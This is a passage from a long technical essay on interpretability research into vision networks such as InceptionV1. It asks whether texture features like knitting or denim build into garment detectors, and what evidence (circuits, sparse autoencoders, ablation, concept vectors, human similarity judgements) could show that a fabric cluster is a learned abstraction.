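Fur units also contribute to a larger circuit, which Olah and colleagues traced across four layers. Dog-head units combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the network distinguishes which way the head faces, because they had thought it might just detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

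This is the closest documented parallel to the composition claim, because a surface texture and several local shapes together contribute to a recognisable part of an object. However, the account does not give fur's share of the total. The researchers planned to test their explanation by editing the weights, which would provide stronger evidence than examining them alone. If fur contributes as they propose, reducing its weights should weaken the response to a furry head by a predictable amount.

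Texture also helps the network find shapes. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine several cues, perhaps most importantly a change from fine to coarse detail. This cue is useful when an object is in focus and its background is not. The same units also respond to changes in colour, mostly regardless of which side has which colour or level of detail. The texture of a cardigan could therefore help InceptionV1 in two ways, by suggesting knitwear and by marking where the cardigan ends. The second would make texture important for recognising a cardigan even if no late unit had a large weight for knitting.

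### The missing garment circuit

No published circuit appears to run from cloth textures to a garment category. The worked examples in InceptionV1 mostly cover curves, boundaries, fur, dogs and cars. Bozoukov mentions that Gorton traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b, but that would not include the fabric units in mixed4b.

Some of the data needed to trace a garment circuit may exist for AlexNet. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* presents an algorithm that scores connections by their contribution to one output category and removes the lowest-scoring ones. It aims to find the smallest set of connections that can still recognise the category. The method covers all 1,000 categories, so it should produce circuits for "cardigan" and "jean". The published summary does not report whether the remaining units respond to cloth, so someone would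 still have to check.

For clothing, the composition claim rests on an analogy with dogs. If fur detectors contribute to dog-head detectors, knitting detectors may contribute to cardigan detectors in the same network. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because dogs are a special case. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and only about three dozen garment classes, so training strongly favours detailed fur detectors. A dog's fur also lies in characteristic directions around its face, while plain knitting looks much the same across a sleeve.

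The "fur coat" class might be the best place to start because the fur detectors are already known. A researcher could follow their connections forward to check whether they help classify fur coats as well as dogs. A positive result would not settle the question for denim and lace, since training on dogs would have developed the fur detectors anyway.

### Why polysemantic units obstruct tracing

A weight between two units is easy to interpret if each unit responds to one thing. Suppose instead that the earlier unit responds to knitting and window blinds, and the later one to cardigans and lizards. A large positive weight could connect knitting with cardigans, but it could also reflect any of the three other pairings. Olah and colleagues point out that if two units have five meanings each, there are 25 possible pairings, all sharing one weight.

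They also describe how this can happen to a feature that starts out clean. The car unit in mixed4c seems to detect only cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A layer can therefore hold more features than it has units, with some interference between them. The interference stays low if the features that share units rarely appear together.

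Knitting might also share units with something that seldom appears near people, since knitting often appears with faces and hands. The path from knitting to cardigans would then run through units that seem unrelated to either.

### Sparse autoencoders in InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) × d_i, summed over all features i

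Here b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction that the autoencoder has learned for feature i, and f_i(x) is the amount of that feature in x. There are more features than units, but most of the amounts are zero for any given x. To achieve this, training usually minimises the sum of two quantities:

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × Σ |f_i(x)|

The training loss has one term that rewards accurate reconstruction and another that penalises large feature activations. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty makes features compete, because each has to improve the reconstruction enough to justify the size of its activation. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and different values can produce different features.

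*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers. The known curve units cover most orientations but leave gaps, and some of the sparse features fill them. One mixed3b unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a larger λ, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was partly a failure of the autoencoder.

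A less prominent example in the same work is more relevant to cloth. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to separate this combination of texture and local shape into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. The same separation would be useful for a unit that responds to the front edge of a cardigan.

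Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. The main experiments on mixed3a and mixed3b used only one branch of each layer. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread over several branches, and even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Autoencoders trained on a single branch can therefore miss features, including any for cloth that combine small and large windows.

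For mixed4a to mixed4e, Bozoukov trained on whole layers. Instead of a penalty, these autoencoders keep the 32 largest amounts and set the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and z is the vector of feature activations. The branches seem to specialise in more than animals. For example, colour features in mixed4d depend heavily on a branch with 1×1 filters. If fabric features were also divided among the branches, the features for the same jumper's blue colour and ribbing might come from different branches.

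The work includes one circuit, in which two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and animals facing right, lead to a feature for animals' faces in mixed4c. That feature then leads to three in mixed4d: one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dogs' legs. The fur feature comes after the pose and face features, which a simple account in which textures come first would not predict. However, the mixed4b features may depend on earlier fur detectors.

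To find each link, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most related to a feature and looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most. The feature most similar to that vector became the next link. This shows that something in the removed vector affected the next layer, but because a whole activation vector contains everything the layer represents at that position, it does not show whether the animal's orientation, its fur or the grass behind it made the difference.

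Sparse autoencoders can also be applied to newer convolutional networks. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one on the final feature stage of a ConvNeXt aircraft classifier. A clothing classifier could be analysed in the same way, but using only the final stage would not show how the network gets from texture to garment.

### One continuous feature or many pieces

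Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question this and replace single directions with blocks of several:

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g, summed over the few active blocks g

D_g is a small set of directions, and z_g is a list of coordinates within it. The length of z_g shows how strongly the block is active, and the coordinates show where in the block the activation lies. For example, a block could represent "curve" by the length of z_g and the curve's orientation by the coordinates.

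The researchers tried this on InceptionV1's curve detectors. Each curve unit responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each sparse feature. One block, by contrast, stayed active for curves of every orientation. As the researchers turned a synthetic curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

m(θ) = Σ [a_n cos(nθ) + c_n sin(nθ)], summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

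Here θ is the orientation, and a_n and c_n are fixed vectors. The n = 1 wave completes one cycle per full turn, so it distinguishes a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The n = 2 wave has the same value for both. The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total. Fel and colleagues conclude that the units and the sparse features are slices of one continuous feature, and that the many separate sparse features are an artefact of the method.

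The finding is convincing for curves, where orientation is a known quantity that the researchers could vary smoothly. Even so, the next layer takes its input from the individual units, with a separate weight for each, so a circuit traced unit by unit still describes the network's actual arithmetic. That description may be awkward, with a dozen connections where one relation between two continuous features would be enough.

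Families of fabrics might be like this too. Fine jersey, ribbed knit and chunky cable knit might be separate features, or they might be positions in one region whose coordinates include the coarseness of the stitches. Nobody seems to have tested this. If they do share one region, the number of "knit features" found in mixed4b would depend largely on the tool used to find them, and a connection from one of them to "cardigan" would show only part of what knitting contributes.

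One suggestive example comes from DINOv3, a recent vision model trained without labels, in which Fel and colleagues found a block for cabbage and cauliflower. Images generated along a path through this block change smoothly from leaves to florets. Blocks in the model typically use two to four dimensions, even when they can use up to 16. However, cabbage and cauliflower are related vegetables, so their block may reflect more than their surfaces.

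Fabrics may also vary less smoothly than curves do. Knits can range gradually from fine to coarse, but it is not clear what would come halfway between denim and lace. A researcher could photograph swatches knitted in ten gauges from the same yarn and check whether one block stays active for all of them while its coordinates change steadily. Repeating the test with denim, corduroy and lace would show whether these fabrics activate the same block or different ones.

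### Linking concepts from layer to layer

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, trace connections between groups of image regions rather than between single units. They start with 50 photographs of one class and divide each into regions with similar activations at the last of the chosen layers, then subdivide those regions at the earlier ones. At each layer, they cluster the regions from all the photographs. They treat each cluster as a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt", and represent it by its average activation.

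To link an earlier concept A to a later concept B, they train a linear classifier to distinguish A's regions from random images, which gives a direction for A in the earlier layer. They then calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would bring each of B's regions closer to B's average:

link from A to B = (regions of B that would move closer) / (all regions of B)

Suppose A is "knitting" and B is "cardigan front". If 80 of B's 100 regions would move closer, the link is 0.8. The link measures how consistent the effect is, so a value of 0.8 would not show that knitting contributes substantially, because all 80 movements could be negligible.

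One published example uses InceptionV1 and the class "jay". The bird concepts in mixed5b draw on bird parts, tree branches and background in mixed4c, while the background concepts in mixed5b draw only on background. The mixed4c concepts draw on colours and parts from an early convolutional layer. Blue jays and other jays become separate concepts by mixed5b. This fits the general idea that later features are composed from earlier ones, but the description does not single out a feather texture, and a branch helps to identify the bird without being part of it. Similarly, a link to "cardigan" might come from a face or a coat hanger rather than from the garment itself.

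Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three other networks and found that the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20, some 30% to 40% of the way through, then fell to about two near the end, typically the object and its background. In a separate comparison, networks trained on images with altered textures had fewer low-level concepts than the original networks, which the researchers attribute to less reliance on texture. This is consistent with texture concepts normally contributing to later ones, although the altered training may have changed much else.

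The links are weak evidence of cause. They describe the effect of an infinitesimal change, and the network might respond differently if the knitting disappeared completely. To check the links, the researchers showed that concepts with stronger paths to a class also tend to get higher scores for that class, but this is only a correlation.

They tested the concepts more directly by suppressing them during classification. With z for an activation vector, q for a concept's average and ε for the strength of suppression, they calculated:

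new z = z − ε × q / ‖q‖

For each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, researchers suppressed one random concept at each of four layers. In every network they tested, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts matter to the network's answers. But suppressing concepts at several layers at once cannot show that one concept affects the class through another.

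### Switching units off

The simplest intervention is to set a unit's output to zero and measure which classes lose accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy for some classes. An average over 1,000 classes could therefore hide a unit's large effect on a single class, such as cardigans.

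In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed larger groups of units from a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a particular class, then removed groups without retraining the network. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column gives the percentage correct when the network only has to distinguish ski resorts from other scenes.

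| Units switched off | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 0.27 |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected the other classes. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

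This is much stronger evidence of cause than a weight or a gradient, because the researchers changed the units and measured the result. They also ranked the units on one set of photographs and tested them on another, so chance in the ranking cannot explain the drop. The ski resort is a partial parallel to clothing, because snow is as much a surface as an object. But the experiment connects units in the last convolutional layer to the final answer, and does not show how those units depend on textures in earlier layers.

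Bau and colleagues chose units for their effect on a class and then looked at what those units detect. A test of the composition claim should instead start with mixed4b units that respond to knitting in blankets and swatches, and compare them with equally active units. It should also record the activity of late cardigan features, because a lower class score alone would not show where the loss occurred.

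With polysemantic units, switching off "knitting" could also remove window blinds or anything else that shares the units. A sparse feature allows a narrower cut, in which one subtracts only that feature's contribution:

new x = x − f_i(x) × d_i

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) argues for this kind of controlled test. Each feature in the paper comes with real photographs that suggest its meaning and a direction that researchers can manipulate to measure its influence.

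If cutting the connections from a knit feature to later cardigan features made the cardigan features respond much less, that would be direct evidence that they are built partly from the knit feature. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the network may also recognise cardigans by their buttons and open fronts, or a second knit feature in the same layer could compensate for the first. The researcher would have to remove the related knit features together before concluding that knitting hardly matters.

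## Is a fabric cluster a learned abstraction?

The abstraction claim requires that the network treat knitting, denim and lace as kinds of the same thing. Its category of cloth would have to include fabrics that look nothing alike and exclude things that only look like fabric. If removing every knit feature from mixed4b made the response to cardigans collapse, that would show only that the network builds its cardigan features partly from knit features.

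The case for the claim needs four premises:

1. Stability: the fabrics stay together when their colour, lighting, scale and garment change.
2. Statistics: simple measurements of an image, such as its colours and edge directions, do not explain the grouping.
3. Labels: the training classes do not explain it either.
4. Use: later layers respond to the grouping itself, and this affects the class scores.

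Evidence for one premise is often not evidence for the others. For example, a unit that responds to blue may have a large effect on the score for jeans without being stable across colours.

### Denim on a mug, wool on a sheep, silk in a dress

Ordinary photographs of clothes are a weak test because nearly everything in them that looks like cloth is cloth. The table gives predictions for some harder cases.

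| Photographs to compare | If the layer groups by look | If it has a category of cloth |
|---|---|---|
| A denim jacket and a mug with a denim print | The mug lies among the denim | The mug lies outside the cloth region |
| A woollen jumper and a sheep | Apart, unless the jumper is as curly as a fleece | Apart, however curly the jumper |
| One dress pattern in cotton and in silk satin | The satin may lie near other shiny surfaces | Both lie in the cloth region |

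The mug with the denim print tests whether the category excludes things that only look like fabric. The photograph has to show the handle or the rim, because anyone could mistake a close crop of the print for real denim. Mixed4b could use the handle or rim as a clue, since its widest receptive field covers the whole picture.

Comparing a sheep with a smooth jumper is not very useful, because a layer that grouped images purely by appearance would separate them anyway. A curly fleece jacket is a better comparison because it looks like the sheep. If the layer placed the jacket near smooth cotton and away from the sheep, visual similarity would be a poor explanation for the grouping.

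A tailor would make the dress twice from the same pattern, once in cotton and once in satin of the same colour. The weave isn't visible at 224 pixels, so the main visible differences are the shine and the way the folds hang. Satin can look like polished metal, so it would be some evidence of a learned abstraction if the layer still grouped it with the cotton. But the layer might be grouping them by their folds alone, and testing a draped sheet of plastic would help rule that out.

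### Changing the colour, the light and the garment

Stability is most likely to fail when colour changes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) converted ImageNet's validation photographs to greyscale and classified them again with InceptionV1. Precision, the share of photographs assigned to a group that belong there, fell by 60% for fruits and 67% for dishes of food, but by 3% or less for seats, electronic equipment and wheeled vehicles. The researchers attribute the difference to the training photographs, in which vehicles come in many colours, so the network learned to recognise them without relying on colour. Precision fell by 84% for lifeboats and 58% for tennis balls, each of which nearly always comes in one colour.

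Denim could be more like the lifeboats than the cars, because a network may depend on a unit for blue to recognise a denim jacket. The class "strawberry" shows how this might work. In one of InceptionV1's middle layers, the four units most relevant to that class respond to red objects, dotted objects, bumpy objects, and triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and greyscale photographs of strawberries do not activate the red unit, and the network often misclassifies them.

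How widely a network tolerates changes in colour matters more than how it learned to. If the training photographs show cardigans in every colour, the network will stop relying on colour, so a cluster that persists in greyscale may reflect only that variety. But people presumably learn to ignore the colour of cardigans in much the same way, by seeing many of them, so learning this way doesn't rule out an abstraction. Orange denim is rare enough that training can hardly have covered it, so finding it beside blue denim would be informative.

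Rotating the photographs is a weak test of whether a fabric cluster is a learned abstraction, because a simple texture detector would pass it. When Alsallakh and colleagues rotated the photographs by 90 degrees, accuracy fell by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, but classes with a distinctive texture or colour, such as zebras, were still classified well. Changing the garment is a better test, because the collars, sleeves and faces around the cloth change with it.

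To measure stability, one needs a number for how tightly cloth holds together. d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, offers a candidate. A self-organising map is a grid of cells, each with its own vector in the layer's full space, and every activation vector goes to the cell with the nearest one. One then compares where a concept's vectors land with where all vectors land:

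relative entropy = Σ p(cell) × log₂[p(cell) / q(cell)], summed over the cells

Here p is the share of the concept's vectors that fall in a cell, and q is the share of all vectors that do. D'Aquin tried several measures on concepts such as "female person" and "realist painter" and found this one suitable. Suppose a map has four cells, each with a quarter of all vectors, and the cloth vectors divide 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The relative entropy is 0.64 bits. It would be zero if the cloth vectors were spread across the cells in the same proportions as all vectors. If converting the photographs to greyscale lowered the figure from 0.64 to 0.10, the cloth region would have depended mostly on colour.

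### What random weights would group

A fabric cluster can be stable without being a result of training. Random filters preserve information about colour and contrast, so some fabrics might cluster together before training starts. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* does not include a map of an untrained network, so it cannot show how much of the fabric region comes from training.

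The indirect evidence is mixed. The hand-designed SIFT descriptor did about as well on texture words as the middle of VGG-16, but Gatys and colleagues could not generate convincing textures using a network with random weights.

For a direct comparison, one would run the same patches through InceptionV1 before and after training, and calculate for each patch of cloth:

margin = s(patch, other fabrics) − s(patch, lookalikes)

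Here s is the average cosine similarity. For a patch of denim, the other fabrics would include lace and satin but not denim. The lookalikes would include the printed mug and, for open fabrics such as mesh, a chain-link fence. A positive margin means that the patch lies closer to other kinds of cloth than to its lookalikes. If the average margin were 0.15 before training and 0.20 after, training would account for only 0.05 of the final margin.

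Activations are never negative, so the vectors in a layer tend to point in broadly the same direction. The comparison should therefore subtract the layer's average vector before computing cosines. It should also use several sets of random weights, because a single set could give an unusual result.

A network with random weights may also be too weak a baseline. Almost any training on photographs improves a network's filters, and a network trained without images of cloth might still group fabrics because it had learned about surfaces in general. A stricter baseline would be a copy of InceptionV1 trained on photographs without clothes, bedding or curtains, which would also exclude most photographs of people. If this copy grouped fabrics just as well, the grouping would give no reason to think the ordinary network had learned a category of cloth.

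A defender of the abstraction claim could answer that every visual category, including the ones people use, ultimately rests on image statistics. This seems right, so the statistics premise depends heavily on the word "simple". If a short list of measurements predicts which patches share the region, those measurements are enough to explain the cluster. The premise is much stronger if the patches can only be described as "cloth".

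InceptionV1 groups some things from very different categories by how they look. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls the features responsible "multi-use". One responds to steam locomotives and also, apparently, to a diver's air tank. Another, in mixed5b, responds to the stitching on a baseball and to the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. If mixed5b can group a baseball with a shark, a denim mug could easily end up among the denim in mixed4b. Some comparisons of two classes turned up no such features, so it is unclear how common they are.

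### Groups that no label names

ImageNet has classes for velvet, wool and jeans but none for lace, silk or cloth in general, so a region that contained all of these would be a grouping that isn't in the labels. Networks do form groups that have no label. Alsallakh and colleagues tabulated which classes networks confuse and found that more than 98% of the errors fell within two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. ImageNet's classes come from a hierarchy that includes such groups. The networks had no access to this hierarchy during training, yet the blocks were visible in AlexNet after one pass through the training data.

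In the same study, linear classifiers trained on each layer's features separated broad groups almost as well in early layers as at the output, while fine distinctions needed deeper layers. The 2019 observation that fabrics come before specific garments may therefore be just another case of broad groups coming before narrow ones.

To find units that respond to a particular group, they calculated a relevance score:

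R = (lower quartile of the unit's responses to the group) / (upper quartile of its responses to everything else)

If R is above 1, at least three-quarters of the group's photographs activate the unit more strongly than three-quarters of the other photographs do. In InceptionV1's first mixed layer, no unit was specific to wheeled vehicles, but by the sixth, the most relevant units could separate them from other classes. One could also calculate R for fabric.

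Two of their observations suggest that the search might fail. Features shared by a group often concern shape, pose or background, whereas colours and certain textures are often common to classes scattered across the hierarchy. They also found no unit with a clear preference for the "devices" group. They attribute this to how much devices vary, and cloth varies a lot too.

Neural collapse also gives reason to suspect that labels determine everything by the end of the network. In this phenomenon, the last-layer vectors of all training images with the same label converge almost to a point. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how complete the collapse is. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels.

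The vectors formed five clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers divided each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. Once they had matched the groups to the classes, the classifier labelled 93% of new photographs correctly, close to what the same design achieves when trained on all ten labels. The finer structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

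By analogy, a network that learned only "jacket" and "skirt" might still separate denim from leather, but not velvet from velour. When Yang and colleagues used natural groupings instead of arbitrary ones, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. The finer structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, so InceptionV1 may not have it.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that the network divided a labelled class into parts that look different, whereas the abstraction claim needs it to group fabrics that look different and have different labels, or none. Another of their experiments comes closer, because it tested whether the network would group images with different labels. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, which gave twenty labels, and the two halves of a class were still relatively close together at the end of training, although less so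 than earlier. But two random halves of "dog" look the same on average, unlike denim and lace.

Retraining InceptionV1 without the velvet, wool and jeans classes would be a useful start. It would not remove all influence of the labels, because distinguishing cloth from other surfaces also helps the network recognise classes such as "cardigan" and "quilt".

### Visual likeness and human categories

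Cloth is a human category, so it helps to compare how networks and people group images. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three photographs. A network's odd one out is the image that remains after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. The table shows the percentage of the time that the networks agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would give 33.3%.

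| The three photographs | Networks as trained | One person with the majority | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1 to 57.4 | 61.9 | 65.7 to 68.6 |
| All from one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 65.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4 to 93.7 | 89.2 | up to 93.2 |

The networks were vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. Those trained on ImageNet's labels came close to the human level when two of the three photographs shared a class. But when all three photographs came from broadly different categories, one of them, ViT-B, scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. A network can therefore learn to recognise velvet without representing it as similar to lace.

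In ViT-B, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. By the same logic, a leopard-print dress might lie closer to leopards than to a plain dress, and the denim mug might lie close to jeans.

These results seem to conflict with those of Alsallakh and colleagues, whose networks rarely confused natural objects with artefacts. The difference in tasks may partly explain this. If the three photographs show a chair, a spoon and a coat, knowing that all three are artefacts does not help. A classifier can also easily read a distinction from a layer even when that distinction has little influence on distances.

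Muttenthaler and colleagues provide some evidence of this from a separate set of everyday objects. They fitted a linear transformation to human choices and applied it to each network's vectors. Agreement with human choices rose from 43.2% to 61.5% for SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, against a human ceiling of 66.7%. Most of the human grouping was therefore already available in SigLIP's vectors. For ViT-B, agreement rose only from 34.9% to 45.5%.

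The researchers then retrained the networks on a large set of simulated judgements from a model fitted to human choices. This brought lizards closer to other animals and gave the results in the last column of the table. The same designs can therefore group images much more as people do, but ordinary training had not led them to. The problem does not seem confined to image classifiers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, did about as well as the stronger vision models had before retraining, or slightly better.

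It is uncertain how far this applies to cloth. The scores average over many kinds of object, and the human similarity ratings within single categories cover animals, cars, fruit, furniture and vegetables, but not clothes. The main comparisons also use vectors from near the end of each network, so they are a poor guide to a middle layer like mixed4b. The instructions allowed people to go by appearance, so their choices don't measure category alone. Shown a denim jacket, a lace collar and the denim mug, some people would surely pick the lace as the odd one out.

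### Using cloth as a group

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives examples of the concept, and removing or altering the part must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The second condition matters here because a layer can contain information that later layers ignore.

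Most of the available evidence concerns particular fabrics and not cloth in general. Hoak and McDaniel's results, for example, suggest that knitting counts towards "dishrag", "wool" and "cardigan". To see why this is not enough, it helps to split a fabric's activation vector into parts:

denim ≈ a + c + d

lace ≈ a + c + l

Here a is the layer's average vector, c is the part all fabrics share, and d and l are specific to denim and lace. A network could classify clothes using only parts like d and l, in which case subtracting c from every vector would make little difference. If the network does use c, subtracting it should lower the scores for jeans, quilts and curtains together, and by more than subtracting an arbitrary vector of the same length.

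A signal for cloth might be useful even to a classifier with no "cloth" class, because it could count as evidence against the great majority of ImageNet's classes at once without identifying any one of them. The signal would not be perfectly reliable, since photographs of hammers and flutes can also show people in clothes.

Been Kim and colleagues (2018) developed testing with concept activation vectors, a method that could estimate c. As Freiesleben describes it, researchers find a concept's direction by training a simple classifier on examples, much as Kowal and colleagues did, then check how adding or subtracting that direction changes the network's predictions. The method showed that Inception-v3 relied on gender to classify aprons, which it associated with women.

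How well a direction represents a concept depends on the examples used to find it. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, the direction for "basketball" may represent orange instead. Photographs of clothes usually include people, so a direction for cloth could partly represent people, and the apron result suggests that this is a real risk. Curtains, quilts and folded fabric would be safer examples.

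### Abstractions, concepts and proxies

According to Freiesleben, the philosopher Buckner argues in *Empiricism without magic* (2018) that convolutional networks can help explain how brains learn abstractions from examples and generate examples from abstractions. Buckner calls what the networks do "transformational abstraction". A fabric cluster that stayed together across colours and garments would fit this view well. But Buckner does not claim that the abstractions match human concepts, so a network could abstract something like "matt, creased and soft-edged" without having a category of cloth.

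Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. One reason to think they learn human concepts is that features learned for one task often work well for another, which would be unlikely if they reflected only quirks of the training data. For example, Kampouris and colleagues' fabric classifiers used features from a network trained on ImageNet. Against this, a change to an image too slight for people to notice can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon.

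In one of his examples, a network has to distinguish sweaters from shoes. It could use their shapes, or cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which he thinks people do not rely on, or accidental features of the dataset, which he says include certain fabrics. His view of texture is debatable, because people surely notice knitting up close, even if shape is easier to see from a distance. But the example shows that a network could sort clothes well using a knit feature much narrower than the human category of cloth.

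Freiesleben is most sceptical about single units. He reports that Räz (2023) finds the evidence from generated images and label scores compelling, though Räz also wants a wider variety of methods. Freiesleben replies that a ResNet can have as many as 37 units for "airplane", and that removing units lowers performance on a class by only about 8% on average. Bau and colleagues' later work partly counters this, since removing 20 well-chosen units from a scene classifier almost eliminated its ability to recognise ski resorts. In any case, a cluster does not depend on single units, because mixing a layer's units by rotation leaves all distances unchanged. Freiesleben's doubts about units therefore do not count against a fabric cluster, but his condition about predictions still applies.

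Boge (2023) argues, in Freiesleben's summary, that networks learn "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in certain contexts but do not capture a concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. A cloth region could satisfy all four premises without any connection to the facts that people cut and sew cloth or that wool comes from sheep. If an abstraction needs such connections, a classifier trained only on labelled photographs is unlikely to have one, whatever its clusters look like.

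The abstraction claim is weaker than this, since it requires only a general category that is more than a group of lookalikes. A proxy could qualify if it still worked when appearance was misleading, but one based on appearance alone would fail on the denim mug.
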